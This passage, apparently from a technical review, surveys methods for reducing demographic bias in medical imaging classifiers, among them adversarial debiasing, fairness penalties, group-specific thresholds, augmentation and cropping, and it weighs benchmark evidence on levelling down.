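The design has three parts. A feature extractor turns the image into features, a diagnosis head turns the features into a score, and an adversary uses the same features to predict the patient's recorded group. The adversary learns to lower its own loss, usually the cross-entropy of its group predictions. The feature extractor and the diagnosis head learn to lower a different quantity:

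task loss − λ × adversary loss

The task loss measures diagnostic errors. Because of the minus sign, the feature extractor's total loss falls as the adversary's predictions get worse, and the developer chooses λ to set how much this counts.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, the task loss is 0.30, and the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If the feature extractor discarded information about the group, the adversary could be reduced to guessing, which has a loss of 0.69. The task loss would also rise, to 0.45, because some of that information helps the diagnosis. With λ = 1, the total loss (task loss minus λ times adversary loss) would fall from 0.19 to −0.24, so training would discard the information. With λ = 0.1, the total would rise from 0.29 to 0.38, so training would keep it.

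Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe a common way to train all three parts together, a gradient reversal layer, which they credit to Ganin and Lempitsky (2015). The layer sits between the feature extractor and the adversary:

1. On the way forward, it passes the features to the adversary unchanged.
2. The training program then works out the gradient, which shows how each adjustable number affects the loss.
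3. The adversary's own numbers change in the usual direction, so its predictions improve.
4. On the way back to the feature extractor, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The extractor therefore changes in the direction that makes those predictions worse.

The goal is to train the feature extractor until the adversary identifies the demographic group no better than chance. Making the adversary consistently wrong is not enough, because an adversary that always picks the wrong one of two groups would be right if its answers were swapped. Developers discard the adversary after training, so the finished classifier needs no demographic labels. During training, however, the adversary learns from the recorded groups, whether or not they are right.

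### What each version equalises

The basic version of adversarial debiasing requires the features to have the same distribution in every group. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) that this implies demographic parity. The diagnosis head calculates the score from the features alone, so the scores must also have the same distribution in every group, and any threshold applied to all groups flags the same proportion of each.

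This is a poor goal if one group has more disease, since even a perfect classifier would violate it. Petersen and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhao and Gordon showing that if a classifier meets the goal, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, however clear the images are. In the screening example with 1,000 patients per group, that difference is 10 percentage points.

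The conflict can be larger for a network that predicts many findings at once, because each finding whose prevalence differs between groups is another clue to the patient's group. These clues may be weak in chest X-rays, since Gichoya and colleagues could predict race from the recorded diagnoses with an AUROC of no more than 0.61.

The second version conditions on the diagnosis, so the features may reveal a patient's group overall, but not among patients with the same outcome label. A developer can do this by training one adversary on patients labeled positive and another on patients labeled negative. If both adversaries do no better than chance and the features retain no information about group within either label, patients labeled positive have the same score distribution in every group, and so do patients labeled negative. Equalized odds then holds at any shared threshold. This version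 allows prevalence to differ between groups, but it relies on the outcome labels to identify who is sick.

Matching the features is also stricter than most uses require, because it makes error rates equal across groups at every threshold, when a clinic needs them to be equal only at the threshold it has chosen. Petersen and colleagues note that, except in unusual cases, scores with equal error rates at every threshold cannot also be calibrated within each group.

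Both versions ignore differences between patients who share a diagnosis. If people in group B reach the hospital later, their disease will be more severe on average. To match the two groups, the feature extractor has to give a severe case in B the same features as a milder case in A, so the method can force it to use the group membership it was supposed to ignore. Two patients with equally severe disease then get different scores because they belong to different groups.

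Petersen and colleagues conclude that completely removing demographic information from a model's features is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. They allow that a milder penalty, which only discourages features from revealing more about the group than the task requires, may be useful.

### What the adversary misses

Demographic information may remain in a network's features even when the adversary predicts the group no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to classify tweets by sentiment (positive or negative) or by whether they mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, sex or age. They then froze the feature extractor and trained a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the group from its features, with chance accuracy at 50%.

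| Task and group | Probe's accuracy, no adversary in training | Probe's accuracy, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary ended at 49.0%, although it had the same design and data as the probe. A probe reached 59.7% on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

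A likely reason is that the features keep changing while the adversary trains. The feature extractor only has to make the current adversary fail, and it can do so by encoding the information in a form that the adversary has not yet learned to detect. A probe trained afterwards has fixed features and can be trained for as long as necessary. The adversary's size can matter too, but larger adversaries gave mixed results, and none of the changes that Elazar and Goldberg tried removed the information completely. Five adversaries at once reduced the probe's accuracy in the first row to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn the main task.

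The problem also occurs outside text. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, recovered considerable information after adversarial training. According to the paper, this is more likely when the adversary has limited capacity or the group is correlated with the target.

Whether demographic information has been removed therefore always depends on the kind of probe used to look for it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method than an adversary and subtracted from the features everything that a linear formula could predict from the patient's sex or race. A small neural network could still predict sex from what remained with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with an AUROC of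 0.91. This matters less if the diagnosis head is linear, as the last layer of many classifiers is, but a more complex head could use the remaining information.

### A two-step method for X-rays and mammograms

Correa, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning*, adapted the technique to two collections from Emory University Hospital. One task was to recognise three conditions or a normal result on 137,985 chest X-rays. The other was to sort 34,134 mammograms into four classes of breast density. In both tasks, they tried to remove information about race.

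Correa and colleagues replace gradient reversal with two separate updates. The first lowers the task loss plus λ times the adversary loss, so the network learns to predict both the diagnosis and the patient's race. The second lowers −λ times the adversary loss, which trains the network to discard information about race. They used λ = 0.53 for both, so the adversary's two effects on the feature extractor nearly cancel when each update is small. The net pressure to remove information about race is therefore probably weaker than it would be with gradient reversal.

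They also tested a partial version that retrains only some layers. To choose the layers, they removed a tenth of a layer's filters (small pattern detectors) and measured how much the predictions of race and diagnosis worsened. They then retrained the layers that mattered most for predicting race, along with all later ones.

For each group they divided its TPR by that of white patients and counted ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 as acceptable.

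| | No debiasing | Partial version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.884 |
| AUROC, no finding | 0.866 | 0.889 | 0.846 |
| AUROC, fatty breast tissue | 0.965 | 0.960 | 0.942 |
| AUROC, extremely dense tissue | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.957 |
| TPR ratio, edema | 1.33 | 1.11 | – |
| TPR ratio, Asian patients, low density | 3.37 | 1.67 | 1.89 |

On the X-rays, only edema initially had an unacceptable ratio. The partial version corrected it, though the share of edema predictions that were correct fell from 50% to 46%. On the mammograms, the partial version halved the largest ratio, but the ratio was still well outside the acceptable range. Asian women more often have dense breasts, so a network that loses information about race may also lose information about density. The full version recognised only 63% of extremely dense breasts, down from 87%.

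Correa and colleagues did not train a new probe on the finished features, so their experiment cannot show whether the smaller gaps came from less information about race or from further training.

### Reading a group and using it

A successful probe shows that the features contain information about the group, but not that the diagnosis depends on it. Suppose a network has two features and classifies a patient as sick when their sum is high, while patients in group A tend to have a high first feature and a low second one. A probe can identify the group by subtracting one feature from the other, but the diagnosis head only adds them. If the sum has the same distribution in both groups, the diagnosis contains no information about the group.

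Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) use a similar example with colours and shapes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. The distinction matters because probes succeed widely. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports significant information about age, race and sex in disease classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs.

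Some gaps come from the make-up of the test set instead. Among CheXpert patients with findings, Glocker and colleagues' classifier wrongly gave the "no finding" label to 23% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. After the researchers resampled the test set to balance the racial groups and match their ages and rates of disease, the same model had a rate of 20% for both groups. For pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, a gap remained, with a TPR of 72% for Black patients and 78% for white patients.

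A more direct test is to change how much demographic information the features contain and see whether the gap changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* by attaching a head that predicts the group and varying the strength and sign of its gradient. Positive values add demographic information and negative values remove it, as an adversary does. The researchers trained 125 models for each task and correlated the amount of information with the size of the gap.

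In a classifier for pleural effusion, the correlation between age information and unfairness was weak, at 0.22. When the researchers dropped patients from the training data so that those with effusion were 11 years older on average than those without, the correlation rose to 0.67. In that setting, removing age information roughly halved the fairness gap and slightly reduced performance. When they balanced the ages of the two groups, the correlation disappeared, even though many of those models still contained as much information about age as the unfair ones. In a classifier for an enlarged heart, the correlation between race information and unfairness was 0.47, and some models were fairer than the original with no loss of performance.

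Their dermatology classifier was clearly less sensitive to acne in older patients and contained a great deal of information about age. Brown and colleagues found no significant link between the two and concluded that a shortcut was probably not the cause. But the correlation for acne was 0.18 (p = 0.07), not far below the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that they accepted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

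Kim and colleagues studied 24 patient characteristics in six pretrained networks. Sex was the easiest to predict from the networks' features, with an AUROC of 0.94, but removing its linear component lowered the AUROC for ten X-ray findings by less than 0.001 on average. Race could be predicted with an AUROC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the average AUROC for the findings by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.77, but removing it lowered the average by 0.018 because it often occurs with those findings. Removing race barely changed the gap in AUROC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

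These results are evidence that a network doesn't necessarily base its diagnoses on all the information it can detect. They are weaker evidence about false alarms and missed cases, because AUROC changes little when one group's scores shift. Earlier studies of chest X-rays found such shifts more often than any other kind of racial difference.

### When removal can help

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask when removal can improve a classifier's performance, as opposed to making groups equal at any price. Again, a dataset counts as biased if the traces of a patient's group in the image help to predict the label once the disease traces are known. Their argument runs as follows:

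1. Group traces always reveal something about the group. Features that reveal nothing about it therefore cannot depend on those traces and can use only the disease traces.
2. Ordinary training uses whatever helps to predict the label and ignores the rest.
3. Removal is effective only if it takes out group information that ordinary training would have put in. Ordinary training puts it in only when it helps to predict the label, so the training data must be biased.
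4. Removal is harmless only if the remaining features contain everything in the image that helps to predict the label in the test data. Since they lack the group traces, those traces must be useless there, so the test data must be unbiased.
5. If the training and test data have the same distribution, either both are biased or neither is. Removal then cannot be both effective and harmless.

The point about harm follows from an identity for mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

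I(label; whole image) = I(label; disease traces) + I(label; group traces, given disease traces)

Features built from the disease traces alone can carry at most the first term on the right, so they lose something unless the second term is zero. Most studies create their test set by randomly splitting one dataset, which gives both parts the same distribution. Jones and colleagues think this explains why benchmarks have found no consistent benefit from removing demographic information.

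The weakest premise is that ordinary training ignores useless information. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network only on sentiment, using tweets balanced so that race was unrelated to sentiment, but a probe could still predict race from the network's features. Removal can therefore take out group information even when the training data are unbiased. This is little reason to use it, because a good classifier gains nothing by losing information that was not helping the diagnosis. Jones and colleagues name one exception. With too little data, a network may rely on group traces by accident, and removal could then help as a form of regularisation. They doubt that this matters for large networks and datasets, but some medical collections are small.

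Traces also don't divide cleanly into two kinds. If disease is plainly visible in every image, group traces add nothing to the prediction, and the data count as unbiased even when one group is sicker. But accurate features would still reveal which group has more disease, so removing all group information would also remove some disease traces. The argument therefore tends to understate the harm of removal.

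The proof defines harm as a loss of information about the recorded label across all patients, so it doesn't show that removal never works. A developer who accepts that loss to get equal error rates has a different goal. Brown and colleagues' fairer classifiers for an enlarged heart don't contradict the proof, since they matched the original classifier's performance but didn't improve on it. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, a classifier can also score worse because it has stopped reproducing those errors.

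### An experiment with 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues tested the argument on the five datasets in the table of subgroup separability, using the same eleven combinations of a dataset with sex, age, race or skin type. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three altered versions of each training set, changing only patients with disease in one group, such as women or non-white patients:

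- For a difference in presentation, they made half of these patients' images less sharp.
- For a difference in prevalence, they dropped half of these patients.
- For a difference in labelling, they relabeled half of them as healthy.

They compared ordinary training, an adversarial method, and a version of that method conditioned on the diagnosis. They ran each on four versions of the data, with eleven combinations and five random starting points, for a total of 660 training runs. All tests used unaltered data.

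When the training data were unaltered too, the adversarial method was about as accurate as ordinary training, or less accurate, in both groups for all eleven combinations. The largest losses were in datasets where a patient's group was hardest to identify from the image, even though there was less information to remove. Jones and colleagues suggest that the faint signs of group membership in these images are mixed up with signs of disease, so removing the signs of group membership damages the signs of disease.

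When the training data were altered, the adversarial method helped most clearly with differences in presentation, where it improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group if subgroup separability was high. It gave little benefit for differences in prevalence or labelling, and where separability was low it made results worse for both groups. The version conditioned on the diagnosis showed the same pattern.

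The role of separability is less certain than the correlation suggests. All six combinations with a separability above 0.9 were chest X-rays, and the other five were skin or retinal images. The X-ray collections are also much larger, and the researchers used the same adversary strength for every dataset. The image type, the dataset size or the fixed adversary strength could have contributed to the result.

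It is surprising that removing demographic information helps so little when labels are wrong. Suppose the two groups are equally large and half of the sick patients in group B are labeled healthy. A network that can tell the groups apart learns to give a clearly sick patient a score of 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If it could not tell them apart, it would give such patients 0.75 in both groups, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so removal ought to help. The small benefit suggests that the adversary did not cleanly separate group traces from disease traces. Jones and colleagues warn that features must depend only on disease traces to be free of group information, but that training against an adversary doesn't guarantee that the network keeps those traces intact.

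The researchers in this experiment also had a test set they could treat as unbiased, which hospitals lack. Without one, a developer cannot confirm that removing demographic information has helped. Jones and colleagues point out that a developer with unbiased data could train on them directly and would not need to remove anything.

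## Fairness penalties, group thresholds and changes to the images

An adversary has to learn how two groups differ before it can push a network to remove the difference. A fairness penalty does without the second network. A fixed formula calculates how far apart the groups' scores are, and the developer adds the result to the loss:

task loss + λ × gap

Developers can also leave the trained network unchanged and set a different threshold for each group, or they can change the images that the network receives.

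### Penalties on the gap between groups

The simplest penalty, mean matching, uses the squared difference between the groups' average scores. The weight λ sets how much diagnostic accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Suppose that 15% of patients are sick and that training could end at any of three networks:

| | Task loss | Difference in average scores | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 5 | Total, λ = 100 |
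|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, large gap | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 4.30 |
| Less accurate, small gap | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Same score for everyone | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

With λ = 0.1 the penalty is too weak to matter, and with λ = 5 the network with the small gap has the lowest total. With λ = 100 the lowest total belongs to a network that has no gap and no diagnostic value, because it gives every patient a score of 0.15. Developers therefore try several values of λ and check both accuracy and gaps on validation data. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) penalises demographic information in a model that writes X-ray reports, and combines performance and the gap in one measure by dividing overall performance by 1 plus the gap. On that measure, a performance of 0.80 with a gap of 0.10 comes to 0.73, which is better than 0.70 with no gap.

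Equal averages can hide large differences. If everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B score 0 and half score 1, both averages are 0.5. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distributions:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are scores from group A, b and b′ are scores from group B, and k measures how similar two scores are. One choice is k = exp(−4d²), where d is the distance between the scores, so k is 1 for identical scores and close to 0 for distant ones. In the example the three averages are 1, 0.51 and 0.37, so MMD² is 0.77. With this k, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

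With a Lagrangian constraint, the developer sets the largest acceptable gap instead of choosing λ. The training program raises λ while the gap is above that limit and lowers it when the gap is below. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) compared a method of this kind with mean matching, MMD and several other corrections on chest X-rays and brain scans, and found that no method was consistently the best.

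As with an adversary, a penalty that covers all patients pushes the classifier towards demographic parity, while one that compares only patients with the same outcome label pushes it towards equalized odds. Comparing within labels makes the penalty noisy, because training programs calculate the gap on small batches of images. In a batch of 64, a group that supplies 6% of the images has about four patients. If 15% of the group are sick, more than half of the batches contain no sick patients from that group.

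*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty based on patients' scores in each batch, without comparing distributions. The method picks the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest, out of all age bands, races and sexes. The penalty grows when those sick patients score below healthy patients in the batch, or when those healthy patients score above sick ones. Giving every patient the same score doesn't avoid the penalty.

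They measured unfairness as 1 minus the average of two ratios, the lowest group TPR divided by the highest and the lowest group FPR divided by the highest. (The screening example, with TPRs of 80% and 68% and FPRs of 10% and 5%, scores 0.325.) On 3,300 retinal maps for glaucoma, the penalty lowered this measure from 0.354 to 0.226, averaged over age, race and sex. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.845 to 0.839, and the results on chest X-rays were similar. Small differences between low false positive rates can affect the measure a lot, since rates of 1% and 2% count as just as unequal as 20% and 40%.

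A fairness term can also reduce one gap and widen another. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023, *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*) replaced cross-entropy with a loss designed to improve results for the group whose sick patients rank worst against healthy patients in general. The gap between groups on this measure fell in 15 of 17 comparisons, by more than 35% in 12 of them, but rose by 32% for race on MIMIC-CXR.

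### Thresholds chosen by group

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) leave the trained model unchanged and adjust only the rule that turns its scores into decisions. To choose each group's thresholds, a developer needs the score, outcome label and demographic label of each patient in a sample. To apply them to new patients, the developer needs each patient's score and group.

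Group thresholds can be simple to calculate. Lotfinia and colleagues set each shared threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores of positive validation images, so that 80% of those images scored above it. Calculating that percentile separately for each group would give a TPR of about 80% in every group, which satisfies equal opportunity.

Moving a group's threshold doesn't change its patients' scores, so their ranking and the group's AUROC stay the same. If a sick patient scores below a healthy one in the same group, any threshold low enough to flag the sick patient also flags the healthy one.

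The score shifts that group thresholds can correct are sometimes large. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, one pneumothorax model wrongly flagged 34% of X-rays from Asian patients without the condition, compared with 11% for Hispanic patients, although its AUROC did not differ significantly by race. Differences between hospitals may explain part of that gap, since all the Hispanic patients were from Boston and most of the Asian patients were from Stanford. The study did not test whether group thresholds would reduce such gaps.

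Now suppose a classifier ranks patients less well in group B, with an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.93 in group A. The counts are again invented.

| | Sick flagged, A (of 200) | Healthy flagged, A (of 800) | Sick flagged, B (of 100) | Healthy flagged, B (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for everyone | 160 (80%) | 80 (10%) | 60 (60%) | 90 (10%) |
| 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B | 160 (80%) | 80 (10%) | 80 (80%) | 225 (25%) |
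| Randomised in A, 0.3 in B | 160 (80%) | 200 (25%) | 80 (80%) | 225 (25%) |

The second row satisfies equal opportunity, with 20 more sick patients found in B but 135 more false alarms. Two fixed thresholds are always enough to satisfy equal opportunity if the TPR changes smoothly with the threshold.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the FPRs have to match as well. A group's ROC curve shows every pair of rates that a single threshold can give. In this example, A's curve lies above B's everywhere except at the ends, where the classifier flags everyone or no one. A threshold that raised A's FPR to 25% would also raise its TPR well above 80%, so no single threshold in A can match both of B's rates.

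Hardt and colleagues propose making some decisions in A at random. Suppose a threshold of 0.7 flags 62% of the sick and 4% of the healthy in A, while a threshold of 0.1 flags 98% and 46%. The new rule flags everyone above 0.7, nobody below 0.1, and half of those in between, chosen by coin toss. It flags 62% + 18% = 80% of the sick and 4% + 21% = 25% of the healthy, the same rates as in B.

This correction gives 120 more healthy people in A a false alarm and helps nobody in B. Researchers call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making results worse for some or all groups and better for none. Hardt and colleagues point out that a classifier with equalized odds can perform only as well as it does in the worst-served group, and they see this as an incentive to build models that work for everyone. In a clinic, however, patients would get the worse results until someone built the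 better model.

Randomisation also treats individuals oddly. In the example, patients in A with scores of 0.2 and 0.6 both have a 50% chance of a positive result, although the second is more likely to be sick. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2023), which uses loan decisions as its example, objects that such rules ignore accurate scores between the two thresholds. It also notes that the odds offered to one group may be unavailable to another, just as no patient in B has a 50% chance at any score.

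Correcting decisions after training has good theoretical support. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is the true probability of the outcome given a person's features and group, no classifier with equalized odds can do better than the best one made from that score and the group. If the score is only close to the true probability, the loss in performance is correspondingly small. The proof assumes that the developer knows exactly how scores, outcomes and groups are distributed. With only 40 sick patients in a group, a measured TPR of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and wrong diagnoses in the sample would also shift the thresholds.

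### Distorting and cropping the images

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. Wang and colleagues rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them and applied a fisheye distortion, hoping to disrupt demographic shortcuts without hiding disease. Networks trained to recognise demographic groups were then worse at identifying race, with the AUROC for Black patients falling from 0.954 to 0.826. The AUROC for sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986.

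The effect on fairness was small. The gap in error rates between racial groups, averaged over ten findings, fell from 0.055 to 0.052, with a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.097 for the second figure. The gap between the sexes fell from 0.027 to 0.021. The distortions hid race much better than sex, so if the method worked by hiding demographic information, the racial gap should have shrunk more than the gap between the sexes. Instead, the gap between the sexes shrank proportionally more, though both changes are too small to settle the question.

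Augmentation can also help without retraining. Wang and colleagues made twelve distorted copies of each test image and averaged the scores that an ordinary network gave them. The racial gap in error rates fell to 0.047, but the gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.044 to 0.060.

Cropping instead removes parts of the image. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained disease classifiers on MIMIC-CXR images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, then trained a probe to predict race from the classifiers' features. On CheXpert images, the AUROC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the diagnostic AUROC stayed almost the same, at 0.738 compared with 0.742. The average gap in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068. On MIMIC-CXR, cropping did not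 reduce race recognition, and the gap rose slightly. Blacking out everything beyond a margin around the lungs lowered the race AUROC on CheXpert further, to 0.566, but also lowered the diagnostic AUROC to 0.696.

### Differences in how hospitals take X-rays

Some of the racial information in X-rays may come from how staff take them. The X-ray beam can pass through the patient from back to front or from front to back, which is usual for people too ill to stand. Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2024 study by William Lotter that found this direction, called the view position, to be a major contributor to race recognition. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter also reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each view. This remedy is attractive because a hospital can apply it without knowing anyone's race.

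View position doesn't explain the whole gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within each hospital, the average difference in false positive rates was significant in 114 of 117 models. When they compared only images with the same view in the same hospital, it was still significant in 102. When they also matched images by age band, it was significant in 88, though the groups were then so small that real differences were harder to detect.

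Matching the machine settings did not hide race either. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) first reduced each image to a count of the pixels in each shade of grey. From these counts alone, a model could separate Black patients from others with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers then limited the data to one model of scanner and to similar tube voltages and exposures, which affect an image's brightness and contrast. A network given the whole images could still predict race with an AUROC of 0.99. Standardising these settings may be good practice, but it leaves plenty of other racial information in the images.

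### Synthetic and reconstructed images

A developer with too few images from one group can train a generative model to make more. In the earlier example with 400 sick patients in A and 40 in B, 360 synthetic images of sick patients in B would make the numbers equal. But these images would add only the variety that the generator had learned from those 40 patients or from other data. Lin and colleagues suggest synthetic images as a possible answer to scarce data but did not test them, and warn that careless use could create new disparities.

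There is some evidence that image-generating software can do this. Hospitals already use AI to reconstruct clear images from noisy ones, such as low-dose X-rays. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) added noise to images, reconstructed them with three kinds of model, and passed the results to ordinary diagnostic networks. Average accuracy hardly changed, but across all their tests the gap between the sexes grew by a median of 24%, from a low starting level. Across 36 combinations of chest finding and reconstruction model, the gap widened significantly in eight and narrowed significantly in none. Retraining the reconstruction models with balanced sampling or an equalized-odds penalty did little to help.

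### When each method needs the patient's group

| | Group needed for training or set-up | Group needed in use | Network needs retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalties | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thresholds by group | Yes, to choose the thresholds | Yes | No |
| Thresholds by view position | No | No, only the view | No |
| Synthetic images for a scarce group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Augmentation | No | No | Not if applied only to new images |
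| Cropping to the lungs | No | No | Yes |

A hospital that doesn't record race can use augmentation, cropping or thresholds by view, but it can't measure whether these methods have narrowed a racial gap among its own patients. Thresholds by group are the most demanding, because someone has to supply each new patient's group before the classifier can make a decision.

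## What tests on clinical images found

Researchers who propose a correction usually choose the datasets they test it on, and they may not have carefully tuned the ordinary classifier they compare it with. Several research teams have therefore compared many methods on the same medical images under the same rules. Few corrections reliably beat balanced or well-tuned ordinary training. Some closed gaps between demographic groups, but often by making results worse for everyone, or only on images from the same source as the training data.

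### Corrections against simple baselines

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Two simple alternatives were balancing by group size and training a separate model for each group. Four aimed at equalized odds: an adversary conditioned on the diagnosis, mean matching, the MMD penalty and a Lagrangian constraint. GroupDRO, Just Train Twice and adversarially reweighted learning aimed to improve results for the worst-off group. The classifiers predicted "no finding", pneumothorax or fracture, and the researchers compared results by patients' race, sex and age.

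The researchers trained five networks on different parts of the data for each setting of a method, then kept the setting with the best average AUROC in the worst-off group. No method significantly outperformed balancing by group size on any measure. Balancing beat ordinary training in some cases, mainly in AUROC. Just Train Twice and adversarially reweighted learning tended to give worse models with poorly calibrated scores.

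Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, asked whether any correction works better across medical imaging in general. Their ten datasets contain chest X-rays, skin and retinal photographs, retinal scans, CT scans of the heart and lungs, and MRI scans of the brain. The smallest has 110 scans and the largest 370,955 images. They trained more than 7,000 models with 11 methods:

- ordinary training
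- resampling to balance the groups
- a separate classifying layer for each group on top of shared features
- three adversarial methods
- two methods that try to store demographic and diagnostic information in separate features
- GroupDRO
- two general methods, SWAD and SAM, which look for solutions where small changes to the network's parameters hardly affect the loss

A method can score best on one dataset by luck, so Zong and colleagues ranked the methods on each combination of dataset and demographic attribute, then averaged each method's ranks. They used the Friedman test to check whether these averages differed by more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test gives the smallest difference between two averages that counts as significant.

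No method significantly outperformed ordinary training in overall AUROC, worst-group AUROC or the AUROC gap between groups, but some may still help. With 11 methods compared across 20 combinations of images and attribute, two average ranks must differ by about 3.4 places to be significant at the 5% level, so a method with a small but real benefit could easily fall short. A correction that only shifts one group's scores also leaves that group's AUROC unchanged.

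SWAD, which averages the network's parameters over many steps of training, ranked first for both overall and worst-group AUROC. It uses no demographic labels and wasn't designed for fairness. Zong and colleagues suggest it did well because most medical datasets have several sources of bias, while a method such as resampling addresses only one.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found a similar result in a newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, after tuning the baseline more thoroughly. They used seven image datasets, two of skin lesions and most of the others of photographs of people. Many debiasing methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and its learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and the gaps between groups, while network depth and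 batch size mattered less.

Augmentation was the exception in Tan and colleagues' tests, where a method that combines several image distortions consistently reduced gaps between groups without lowering accuracy. It takes little enough effort to try first, although the distortions that Wang and colleagues applied to chest X-rays had only a small effect. Tan and colleagues also tested large models that answer questions about images, some with more than 100 billion parameters. These had higher average accuracy than the specialised classifiers but similar gaps, and larger models were only slightly fairer than smaller ones.

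### How a gap closes when results get worse

In the 2022 chest X-ray comparison, the methods designed to achieve equalized odds could do so. The researchers trained networks to predict "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR, raising the weight λ of the adversary and of the two matching penalties. At high values of λ, the racial groups' TPRs, FPRs and average scores converged, but AUROC dropped sharply and calibration got worse. No group benefited, because whenever a group's TPR rose, its specificity (1 − FPR) fell correspondingly.

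This is levelling down, and it happens easily because a network can always narrow a gap by discarding information that helps the better-served group. Finding new signs of disease in the other group's images is much harder, and a penalty on the gap rewards both methods equally.

*Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) reports an extreme case. It tests attribute neutralizers, which are networks that edit an X-ray to make the patient's sex or age harder to recognise. The diagnostic classifier then trains on the edited images. Solomon and colleagues retrained an existing neutralizer built on a convolutional network, which analyses an image through small local filters, and built another around a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. They tested both on ChestX-ray14,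 and the table gives the median over 15 findings.

| Training images | AUROC, worse-off sex | Gap between sexes | AUROC, worse-off age group | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.760 | 0.031 | 0.731 | 0.052 |
| Original, balanced sampling | 0.749 | 0.030 | 0.737 | 0.049 |
| Edited by transformer version | 0.746 | 0.026 | 0.698 | 0.053 |
| Edited by convolutional version | 0.486 | 0.022 | 0.490 | 0.019 |

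The classifiers with the smallest gaps in the table do no better than guessing, so ranking the four rows by gap alone would put the useless one first. A technical fault may explain the poor performance, since the convolutional version barely changed the images and another network could still recognise sex from them with an AUROC of 0.996. The neutralizer's original developers had reported a gap between the sexes of 0.006, with an AUROC of 0.776 for the worse-off sex, but the retrained version did not come close to matching those results.

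The transformer version hid some demographic information. At the setting intended to give a neutral image, the AUROC for recognising sex fell from 0.997 to 0.83. The gap in diagnostic performance between the sexes narrowed slightly, but performance fell a little for the worse-off sex and clearly for the worse-off age group.

### Equal rates or the best attainable result

Researchers disagree about what a correction should aim for because of levelling down. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer has trained three models, and 80% of patients belong to group A.

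| | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 78% | 87.6% | 12 |
| Model 2 | 87% | 83% | 86.2% | 4 |
| Model 3 | 81% | 81% | 81.0% | 0 |

A developer who wants equal rates would choose model 3, although model 2 is more accurate in both groups. Under max-min fairness, also called minimax fairness, the developer would instead choose model 2, because its worst-off group gets a better result than the worst-off group of any other model.

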